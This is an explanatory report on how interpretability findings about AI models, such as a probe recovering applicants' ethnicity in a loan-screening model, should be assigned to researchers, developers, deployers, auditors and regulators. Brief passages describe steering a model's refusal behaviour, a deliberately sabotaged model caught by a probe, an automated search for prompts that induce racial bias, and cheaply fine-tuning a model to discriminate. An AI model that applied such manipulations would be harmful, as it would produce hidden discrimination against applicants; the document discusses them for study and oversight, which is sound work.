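# Who should act on interpretability findings: researchers, developers, deployers, auditors or regulators

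## What is an interpretability finding, and who could act on one?

Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain what an AI model does by examining how it works inside. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings a computer adjusts automatically as it processes large amounts of data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Testing a finished model shows how it behaves on the inputs testers thought to try. Interpretability researchers want to know why it behaves that way, partly to predict what it will do on other inputs.

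An interpretability finding is a claim about how a model represents or processes something, based on the model's inner workings and not only on its outputs. For example, the claim that a model computes something close to an applicant's ethnicity before reaching its answer is an interpretability finding, while the claim that it rejects more applicants from the east of the city is a finding about outputs. Either kind of finding changes something only when somebody makes a decision because of it, such as to retrain the model, stop using it or tighten the rules for models of its kind. The person who makes the finding often has no power to make that decision.

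### Looking inside a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Language models are usually transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer updates by adding to them.

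Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept. They often look for a direction, which is a fixed combination of activations that grows larger when the concept is present. Models seem to represent many concepts this way, though Barez and colleagues list well-documented exceptions.

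The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from inputs that have some property and from inputs that lack it, then fits a basic classifier to tell them apart. The classifier has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, W and b are numbers fitted to the examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so careful researchers also train a probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the original probe does.

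A probe can only find what its maker thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a short list of active features z, drawn from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D(z) is the rebuilt version of h. The first term penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features at once. People or other models then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. These labels are guesses. The features themselves can also differ substantially between two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points, according to Barez and colleagues.

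Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. A common method takes the average activations for one kind of input and subtracts the average for another kind. It then adds a multiple α of the difference v to the model's activations h, giving h + αv. Researchers have used a single such direction to make chat models more or less likely to refuse requests.

### From correlation to cause

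A successful probe establishes only a correlation. It may have detected something that accompanies the property, and even if it detected the property itself, the model's later layers may never use that property. Barez and colleagues accept probing as a way to check whether a model holds sensitive information and to generate hypotheses, but not as proof that the model uses what the probe found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that nobody should say a model "encodes" a concept before showing that the model uses it, whereas Barez and colleagues use the word even when the information is only present. Readers therefore have to check whether "the model encodes ethnicity" means that the model uses information about ethnicity or merely contains it.

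To show cause rather than correlation, a researcher has to change something inside the model and observe the output. One method deletes the direction that the probe found and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The information mattered if the model's answers change, but the result is less clear if they don't, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, copies part of the activations from one input into the processing of another.

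Such experiments regularly find that what a probe can read from a model's activations differs from what drives the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an SAE to split activations into features, some of which mattered to both a probe and the model's output, and some only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number of probe-only or random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, transplanted activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them, so a poor probe result doesn't show that the model isn't using the information.

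Some uses of a finding don't require a causal claim. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe can work as an alarm without showing what causes the misbehaviour, as long as it goes off at the right moment, but an accusation of discrimination needs evidence of cause.

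The real study closest to a lending decision shows how much the result depends on the kind of test. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model (one whose weights anyone may download). The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second, a gap well within chance. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. When the researchers added that difference back into certain middle layers at high strength, the model refused almost all of the 32 White-name applications in the test sample that it had previously approved. Adding a difference computed between two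 sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect. Using SAEs at four layers, the researchers found no feature that represented race.

This is limited causal evidence. It shows that amplifying the racial signal can change a decision, but not that the signal changes decisions when nobody interferes, and the equal approval rates suggest that in this test it did not. Tripathy and Buckmann treat the signal as a vulnerability, and they have some evidence for this. They had a second AI model search for instructions to the lending model that would open a racial gap without mentioning race. In the most successful of four runs, approval rates were 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names; in the least successful, they were 19.6% and 17.8%. So a signal that does no harm under one set of instructions may do harm under another, and the company that uses the model usually writes the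 instructions.

### Three levels of access

Probes and SAEs require access to a model's activations, and steering requires the ability to change them. Whether a person can produce an interpretability finding, or check someone else's, therefore depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, drawing on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights and activations in full.

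Papers agree more on the names of the access levels than on what each level includes. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as part of white-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data, source code and internal documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and records that a company holds when it runs another firm's model, none of which contain activations. A contract that promises an auditor grey-box access could therefore mean different things, and under the last definition the auditor could not train a probe.

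For open-weight models, anyone with the hardware and skill has white-box access. For closed models, the developer decides who gets it. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to model internals.

### When a finding is actionable

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give the most useful definition of the link between a finding and a decision. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability itself. Insights include findings about how a model represents or processes inputs. Actions are decisions that people make in response to those insights and would not have made otherwise. By this definition, if a bank was already going to drop a model because of its cost, a finding about the model's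 internals led to no action, even if it supported the decision.

Orgad and colleagues grade actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "This could inform research on fairness" at the low end to a full specification that an engineer could carry out at the high end. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Work can score low on both and still prove valuable. For example, they cite a 2021 paper that described certain layers as a kind of memory. It proposed no particular action, but it led others to develop and test methods for editing facts in a model. Work can also be very concrete but largely untested, which may be the riskier combination for someone reading quickly.

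They then match audiences with the actions open to them and the kind of output each one needs.

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy models | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
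| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; adjust their own way of working | Explanations in the terms of their field |
| End users | Trust an output or override it | A plain rationale; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | System-level summaries |

Orgad and colleagues wrote this table to help researchers choose an audience, and it does that well, but it is less useful for deciding who has a duty to act. The last row groups policymakers with auditors and gives both "system-level summaries", although they do different work. An auditor has to find out whether a claim is true, and should write the summary rather than rely on one. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors who want to offer more than basic assurance will often need weights, activations or the ability to modify the model. A regulator has to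 decide whether to demand information, impose conditions or punish, and may be able to start from someone else's summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a web companion to the paper, lists only policymakers in that row, so auditors do not appear in its table.

The first row has a similar problem. A company's engineers and a university researcher may run the same analysis on the same model, but only the engineers can change the version that customers use.

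The question of audience is older than this debate. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They described six roles around a machine-learning system:

- creators, who own or build it
- operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs
- executors, who make decisions on the strength of those outputs
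- decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect
- data-subjects, whose personal data went into the training
- examiners, who audit or investigate it

One of their scenarios is a loan application. The lender's counter staff operate the system, its senior staff are the executors because they set the rules for using the output, and the applicant is the decision-subject. If the lender built the system itself, it is also the creator.

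Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, objected that such roles conflate what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient both make decisions using a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations. An auditor might want as much detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. This also helps in assigning duties, provided that power is considered separately too, because an actor may understand a finding perfectly and be unable to act on it.

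### Five actors

Five kinds of actor could respond to an interpretability finding. The table gives the usual position of each.

| Actor | What it usually knows | What it can change | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The method and its weak points; seldom how a company uses the model | What other people learn, and when | Employer, funders, academic peers |
| Developer, which trains the model and controls its weights | Weights, activations, training data, internal tests | The model, its release and its documentation | Owners, customers, regulators, courts |
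| Deployer, which uses the model in its own service or decisions | Its own customers, instructions and outcomes; seldom the internals | Where and how it uses the model, and whether it continues | Customers, and the regulators of its own trade |
| Auditor, which checks claims and does not work under the direction of the firm it checks | The standard to apply, and whatever the firm or the law lets it see | Its published opinion | The client, professional bodies and, ideally, the public |
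| Regulator, a public authority with legal powers | What firms report or hand over on demand | The conditions under which the others work; penalties | Government, legislature, courts |

None of the five groups has a complete view. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often come across behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The table leaves out the people the model makes decisions about because they can rarely do more than complain or contest a decision. The five groups owe whatever duties they have to these people.

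The rows describe roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. If a bank downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own past loans, it is still a deployer, since it makes lending decisions with the model. It also controls the weights of its own version, so it can probe, steer and retrain that version as a developer would. But it does not know what data the original developer used, and it cannot repair the copies that other banks have downloaded. If its version has a fault, the bank may have caused it. Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately trained a 12-billion-parameter model to refuse applicants with Black-associated names by adjusting only 5,888 parameters, for less than a dollar of computing time. A bank whose loan records contain old discrimination could conceivably do something similar by accident.

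An institution's authority does not automatically pass to its staff. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, which is also a financial regulator, but they state in their paper that its views are not the Bank's. Their finding has the standing of research, and no lender has to respond to it.

### The loan-screening case

An invented case, similar to published research, will make the differences between the actors easier to follow. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports signs that a language model treated the university an applicant had attended as an indicator of race. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) examines decisions such as university admissions and describes a search for the part of a model's activations where an intervention has the same effect as changing the applicant's race.

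In the invented case, a bank uses a language model to screen applications for personal loans. Another company trained the model and published its weights. The bank has not fine-tuned the model and runs it with its own instructions. The application form does not ask about ethnicity.

A university researcher with no ties to either company downloads the weights and runs several thousand made-up loan applications through the model. Each fictional applicant has an ethnicity, which the application does not mention, and a postcode that reflects where people of that ethnicity actually live. A linear probe on a middle layer's activations recovers the applicants' ethnicity far better than chance, mainly through the postcode. The result suggests that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity when it screens applications.

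The researcher has not yet removed the signal or steered along it, so nobody knows whether it affects the model's recommendations. Nor has the researcher seen the bank's instructions, its real applicants or its decisions. The bank has those records but has never examined the model's activations, and the developer has never tested the model on loan applications. No auditor has looked at the system, and the financial regulator does not know about the finding.

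## On what grounds should the duty to act fall on one actor and not another?

In the loan-screening case, the researcher can't change anything at the bank, which doesn't know that a change may be needed. Whether either has a duty to act depends partly on what acting would involve.

### Six ways to act

Orgad and colleagues sort actions into those that change a model's output, those that change what people do with that output, and those that shape later models and rules. Assigning duties needs finer categories, because checking a claim and issuing an order require different powers.

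| Act | What it would involve in the loan case | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Removing the ethnicity signal to see whether recommendations change; repeating the test with the bank's instructions and real applications | The researcher can do the first part; the second needs the bank |
| Repairing | Changing the weights, the instructions or the information the model receives | The developer for the published version; the bank for its own copy |
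| Restricting use | Suspending the model, or giving some applications to staff | The bank |
| Warning | Telling the people who use the model, or those it affects | Anyone who knows of the finding |
| Verifying | Checking the finding, or a later claim of repair, without relying on whoever made it | An auditor or a second researcher |
| Compelling | Ordering the bank or the developer to do any of these things | A regulator or a court |

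"The developer should act" could mean that it should investigate, retrain the model or warn the people who downloaded it. If the only evidence is one probe result with no causal test behind it, a developer could reasonably refuse to retrain the model, but it would have much less excuse for withholding the result from a bank that asked for it.

### Five grounds for a duty

Philosophers use the term remedial responsibility for a special duty to remedy a bad situation. David Miller, who developed a theory of it for suffering in other countries, argues that where people could relieve suffering, we are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for doing so (quoted in Brooks). His argument doesn't settle who that should be. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) lists several connections that can give one party a duty towards another, including causing the other's situation, being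 to blame for it, benefiting from it and being especially able to remedy it. For interpretability findings, knowledge of the risk and independence from the result also matter.

**Knowledge.** *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In the loan case, only the researcher knows about the ethnicity signal, so on this ground the duty falls first on the researcher, who should at least warn the bank and the developer. But this knowledge is easy to pass on, and once the researcher has written to them, neither can plead ignorance of the finding.

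**Power.** *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) discusses what Miller calls the capacity principle, which holds that remedial duties should go to those who can best carry them out. For example, the strongest swimmer on a beach should go in after a drowning child. Miller worries that capacity combines effectiveness with burden, and that the most effective rescuer may also be the one for whom the rescue is most burdensome. The developer is best placed to correct the published model for every user, but that means more training and testing. The bank can't correct anybody else's copy, but it can quickly hand its own applications back to staff. If the aim is to protect this bank's applicants, the duty should fall on the bank on grounds of power.

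**Cost of prevention.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted accident law to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them (Posner 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). A useful shortcut is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible, meaning the party who could prevent the harm at least expense. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) write the aim as minimising c(x) + d(x), where x is the level of care, c(x) is the cost of that care and d(x) is the expected harm. The best level is where c′(x) = −d′(x), so that the last pound spent on care reduces expected harm by one pound.

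In the loan case, whether the developer or the banks can fix the problem more cheaply depends on how many banks use the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that repairing the model would cost the developer £600,000 and that the repair would work, which is far from certain. Each bank could instead protect its own applicants for £20,000 by withholding postcodes and testing the result. Switching to the repaired version would cost each bank £5,000, a saving of £15,000, so the repair is cheaper overall only if more than 40 banks use the model. If only one bank uses it, that bank is by far the cheapest cost avoider.

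Posner, a US appeals judge, admired this framework but complained that Calabresi had condemned the existing law of negligence without studying how it worked in practice. A similar caution applies here, because the calculation is only as reliable as its cost estimates, and a bank that has never examined a model's activations will struggle to produce any.

**Cause and profit.** Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that how fair it is to make people pay compensation for a harm depends on how responsible they are for it. If the model does treat applicants differently by ethnicity, the developer and the bank both contributed. The developer trained a model that links postcodes with ethnicity, and the bank gave it postcodes and let it influence lending. The bank also gains from faster screening, whereas a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing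 from this use. The researcher neither caused the risk nor profits from it, which is a good reason not to make the researcher pay for the follow-up work.

Thompson rejects the kind of excuse the developer might offer, that any rival's model would have learned the same link. If this excused one developer, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions uses contribution as a legal test. The law firm Finnegan explains that in discrimination cases, the law divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. The law covers financial services, and developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI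 Act* (2026). The developer of a general-purpose model would presumably argue that lending was never its intended purpose. If that argument succeeded, the bank using the model would face the claim alone.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that lawsuits tend to target the richest party, which will often be the developer, rather than the party most at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, cites earlier work by Hans that found no support for a simple "deep pockets" account of judgments against companies. Both could be right, since claimants choose whom to sue before juries decide.

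**Independence** matters mainly for verifying the finding. The bank and the developer would both prefer it to be wrong, and the researcher would probably prefer it to be right, so all three are poor choices to confirm it. That leaves an auditor, a second researcher or the regulator's own staff. Thompson warns that an overseer needs both independence and knowledge, which conflict because much of the knowledge comes from years spent among insiders. For example, an auditor who has never worked with lenders may be impartial but miss the problem.

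*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity together. But when a risk is discovered, the researcher knows about it and has no control, while both companies have contributed to it and have some control but don't yet know about it. The combined test doesn't rank these grounds. The conflict eases if each ground is matched to the act it best supports. Knowing about the risk is a reason to warn others, and being able to repair or restrict the system easily is a reason to do so. Having caused or profited from the risk is a reason to pay for that work, even when somebody else is better placed to do it.

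### The problem of many hands

Even so, several actors may have contributed to a result without any of them seeming responsible enough to answer for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions were to hold responsible either whoever sat at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for asking what each person had caused and could have done differently. In the 2017 work he adds that people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, as with the researcher and the bank.

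Thompson's officials worked for the same government, but in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe AI systems whose production, deployment and use are split between separate companies. Each company has what they call an accountability horizon, meaning that it knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Developers often don't know what their customers use a model for, and customers don't know how the developer trained it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no one knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably.

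*Position is Power* (2025) makes the same point about system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a model. Each company in the chain can add its own instructions and see only those. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that two companies' choices can also combine to cause a fault that neither choice would have caused alone. In the loan case, for example, the model's link between postcode and ethnicity might do no harm if the model were used to sort mail instead.

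Cobbe and colleagues mostly have in mind models that the provider runs and customers use over the internet. Such a provider can change or withdraw the service at will, and its contracts typically disclaim liability for what customers do with it. The loan case is different because the developer published the weights and can no longer change the bank's copy. If the developer hosted the model instead, it could repair the model for every customer at once. So the argument from power is a much stronger reason to place the duty on the developer when the model is a service.

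European data-protection law offers one way to divide responsibility along a chain. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice looks at who actually influences the processing of personal data, regardless of the contract's terms. Several companies can be responsible at once, each usually only for the parts it influences. By analogy, the developer in the loan case would be responsible for training the model and the bank for sending it postcodes. This approach works less well when a fault comes from the combination of the two.

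### First and backup duties

Thompson accepts that if everyone shares responsibility, probably no one will do anything. In the loan case, the developer could regard lending as the bank's business, the bank could regard the weights as the developer's, and the regulator could wait for a complaint. Each position is defensible, but the model would keep screening applications while no one acted.

Thompson proposes naming someone in advance who must watch for faults in how an organisation works and see that they are corrected. If that person fails, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. His example of the opposite approach is the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that naming culprits would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks that, as a result, the commission's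 report gave later decision-makers inadequate guidance.

The same idea can work between organisations if one actor has the first duty to act and another has a backup duty. The bank could be first in line to restrict the model's use, because it controls the lending decision, and the regulator could step in if the bank did nothing. The developer could be first in line to repair the model, and the bank could stop using it if no repair arrived. Several actors would still share responsibility, but they would not all be waiting for one another.

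For this to work, the backup actor must know when the first has failed, so there must be a deadline and someone must report whether the first actor met it. Otherwise the regulator in the example would not know that it had to act. The backup actor also needs a power that does not depend on the first actor's cooperation. A bank that can only ask the developer for a repair cannot serve as the backup for repairs, though it can still serve as the backup for protecting its applicants.

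A backup can also give the first actor a reason to wait, as when the bank knows the regulator will eventually pay for the investigation. The remedy is to let whoever steps in recover the cost from whoever should have acted. Joint and several liability does something similar. A victim can collect full compensation from any party at fault, and that party then seeks the others' shares. Where each party owes only its own share, the victim bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. Colorado's new law divides fault by share and, as Finnegan notes, adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law provides.

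### Duties without the means to fulfil them

Ranking actors by responsibility achieves little if the one ranked first can't do what the duty requires. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for this reason. Under the draft, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could become responsible for meeting the legal requirements on training and testing. The provider, which controlled both, would have had no obligations. Cobbe and colleagues feared that customers would pretend to comply.

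This looks like a mistake on Thompson's account, because people are responsible only to the extent that they could have done otherwise. But the law does not always follow that principle. Posner recalls a passage by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a man born hasty and awkward, who is always having accidents. His neighbours suffer just as much as if he were careless, and the law holds him to the ordinary standard and makes him pay for the harm, even if he can't meet that standard.

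The duty to act should be assigned separately from the duty to pay compensation. There is no point in ordering a bank to correct a training process that finished before the bank downloaded the model. But it may still be fair to make the bank compensate applicants harmed by the model, since the bank chose the model and benefits from it.

Actors also tend to have more options than they admit. Thompson says officials who claim to have had no choice usually mean they disliked the choices available, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. A bank without interpretability staff can hire some, ask a university for help, withhold postcodes from the model or go back to human screening. Some of these options are expensive, but none is impossible. A researcher with no influence over the bank can still write to it.

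Some actors lack the means to act because they gave them up. The developer cannot recall the model because it chose to publish the weights. That decision may have been a good one, and it allowed the researcher to find the signal. But if duties depended only on present control, a company could escape them by giving up control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies a similar problem with basing liability on culpability, since operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. It is fairer to base duties on the power an actor had when the risk was foreseeable. This would not oblige the developer to recall every copy, which it can't do, but it would support a duty to publish a warning where people download the model.

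### Choosing not to look

Similarly, if knowing about a risk creates a duty to act, a company may prefer not to know. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a system's logs or a developer's internal risk assessments have identified a potential harm, the law should treat the developer as having known about it. That seems fair to the victims, since a company should not be able to record a warning and then deny knowing about it. On its own, however, the rule exposes a careful developer to more liability than one that runs no tests.

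Thompson argues that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who did not foresee a particular mistake are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Researchers have published signs of models using proxies for race in financial decisions, so a bank that uses a language model for lending can no longer call the possibility unforeseeable. The bank may have a good excuse for not knowing about this signal in this layer, but it has a poor excuse for never having tested for proxies.

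Actors need not look for every possible fault, because the possibilities are endless and probes cost money and raise false alarms. A formula from the American judge Learned Hand suggests a limit. As Schäfer and Schönenberger explain it, a person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a test for ethnicity signals costs a bank £20,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing discrimination that would cost applicants £1 million. The expected benefit is £50,000, so the bank should run the test.

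The bank may value the test differently, because rejected applicants rarely learn why a model marked them down. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm it causes, the test is worth £10,000 to it and it won't pay for one. Strict liability, under which the party that causes harm pays however careful it was, solves part of the problem. The bank can no longer avoid liability by pleading ignorance, and it has to work out which precautions are worthwhile, which it is best placed to do because it knows its own business best. But Schäfer and Schönenberger show that strict liability also produces too little care when compensation falls short of the harm, so it cannot make the bank look for harm that it expects nobody to discover.

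The alternative is to require the search itself, whether or not anyone has complained. Colorado has moved away from this. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the state's new law drops the earlier version's impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, and takes effect on January 1, 2027 if the state finishes its rules in time. Goodwin suggests that the liability provisions may lead companies to do these assessments anyway. That is plausible for harms that applicants can see and prove, but they cannot see a signal inside a model. The case for an explicit duty to look is therefore stronger for interpretability findings than for most other risks.

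## How much evidence does each actor need before acting?

A duty to look would produce many findings, most of them uncertain. In the loan-screening case, the researcher's probe recovers applicants' ethnicity, which may or may not affect the bank's decisions. The bank would probably never act if it waited for certainty, but it would waste money on false alarms if it acted on every such result. The evidence it needs depends on what it would do about the finding, and a regulator considering the same finding may need far more.

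### The decision behind a finding

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation of a model is worth only what it adds to somebody's decision. They want researchers to define that decision before they test the explanation. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, lists what the definition must contain. Applied to the loan case, the parts are:

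- the possible states of the world (the model marks applicants down for their ethnicity, or it doesn't)
- the available actions (carry on, withhold postcodes, have staff review applications, drop the model)
- the signal, meaning everything the decision-maker sees before choosing
- a scoring rule, which gives the value of each action in each state
- the true joint distribution, meaning how often each signal occurs together with each state

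Hullman's example is an auditor who must say whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation and the labels of the most active SAE features, and scores a point for each correct answer. If the researchers leave any of this vague, they can't tell whether a poor result means that the method failed, the task was too hard, or the auditors assumed a different scoring rule.

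The definition also lets us measure precisely what a signal is worth. Let s be the state, a the action, u(a, s) the score and V the signal. Someone who knows only how common each state is can expect a score of at most R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. Someone who also sees the signal can choose the best action for each of its values and expect R_V = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V]]. The value of information is the difference, R_V − R₀. A signal that never changes the best action has no value by this measure, even if it interests scientists. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, the value of information is an upper bound, because people may misread a signal or give it too much or too little weight.

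### Can an explanation add anything?

Suppose a user sees an input x and the model's output ŷ, and a program computes an explanation z from those two. Hullman and colleagues prove that z has no value to an ideal reasoner, who could work out z unaided and so replace any decision rule that uses z with one that uses only x and ŷ. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a version of this result for activations. If a model with fixed weights computes activations A from visible information O, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means A holds no information about the outcome Y beyond what O already holds.

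People can't compute in their heads everything that the available information implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) argues that computation can create usable information for a reasoner with limited resources. Its example is an encrypted message, which contains its plain text even if the reader can't extract it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of how much structure such a reasoner can extract from data. Hullman and colleagues accept that people have these limits. They describe users who misjudge what the evidence implies and users who judge it correctly but choose badly, and explanations can help both.

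How much explanations help people varies by task. Hullman and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people judged short texts with an AI's help. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction made people 10 percentage points more accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the explanation's content. For telling positive product reviews from negative ones, no explanation changed accuracy by more than two points.

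The 2026 version of the paper also includes a run of the toxic-data audit with a language model playing the auditor. Three SAE features contained nearly all the value an ideal reasoner could have extracted, but the simulated auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. It evidently missed much of that value, although human auditors might do better or worse.

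The theorem's second limit is that it takes the model as given, which matters more for hidden faults because an auditor's question is usually about the model itself. Two models can give the same answer to the same prompt while their activations differ, and someone who sees only the text can't recover that difference. In the toxic-data audit, the auditor had to work out which of two models had produced the text, so the SAE features could in principle have added information even for an ideal reasoner. The researchers' estimation method assumes they can't. It sorts inputs within groups that share an explanation, so anything the explanation reveals counts as already contained in the input.

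*Inside-Out* (2025) provides direct evidence that activations can be more informative than outputs in practice. Researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of three language models to judge whether candidate answers to factual questions were correct. The classifier ranked the answers better than any method based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

Who gains from a finding therefore depends on access. The bank in the loan case has downloaded the weights, so it lacks only the skill and the time to compute the activations. A bank that rented a closed model would see only its own inputs and the model's outputs. It could learn things from somebody else's finding that it had no way to work out or check itself. Gao's rule for such cases is that anyone who claims an activation adds information should state what the comparison left out.

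### When to act

Once a finding has changed the probability of a fault, the decision-maker still has to choose. Let P be the probability that the fault is real, C the cost of acting when there is no fault, and L the loss from failing to act when there is one. A correct decision costs nothing on this scale. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − P)C and doing nothing has an expected cost of PL. Acting is better when PL > (1 − P)C, which rearranges to

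P > C/(C + L).

The rule comes from medicine. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets it out using four outcomes, for patients with and without the disease, treated and untreated. Here, C is how much worse off a healthy patient is if treated, and L is how much worse off a sick patient is if untreated. If the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly, a doctor should treat on quite weak evidence.

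Pauker and his co-workers added a second threshold in 1980, as *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders another test in between. The middle zone is probably the largest for interpretability findings, because a second experiment usually costs much less than retraining or withdrawing a model.

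The rule needs numbers for C and L, which can be hard to find. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of the psychological burden of preventive surgery, and the harm from discrimination is also hard to quantify. Some people would also object to weighing unequal treatment against a bank's costs at all. But a bank that refuses to name any figures still sets a threshold whenever it decides whether to act, and nobody else can examine that threshold.

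### The same flag for a deployer and a regulator

In this invented example, one model in 1,000 has a certain hidden fault. An interpretability test catches 95% of faulty models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 models, the test flags 95 of the 100 faulty models and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. A flagged model therefore has a 95 in 1,094 chance of being faulty, or 8.7%. Most flags are false alarms, even though the test is good, because sound models are so much more common than faulty ones.

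Suppose a deployer can respond by having staff review the model's decisions. If a needless review causes a loss of 1 and a missed fault causes a loss of 50, the threshold for acting is 1/51, or 2.0%. An 8.7% probability of a fault is above that, so the deployer should start the review. Suppose also that a regulator is considering whether to suspend the model for everyone. A needless suspension causes a loss of 500, because many firms rely on the model, and a missed fault again causes a loss of 50. The regulator's threshold is 500/550, or 90.9%, so it should not suspend the model given the same probability of a fault.

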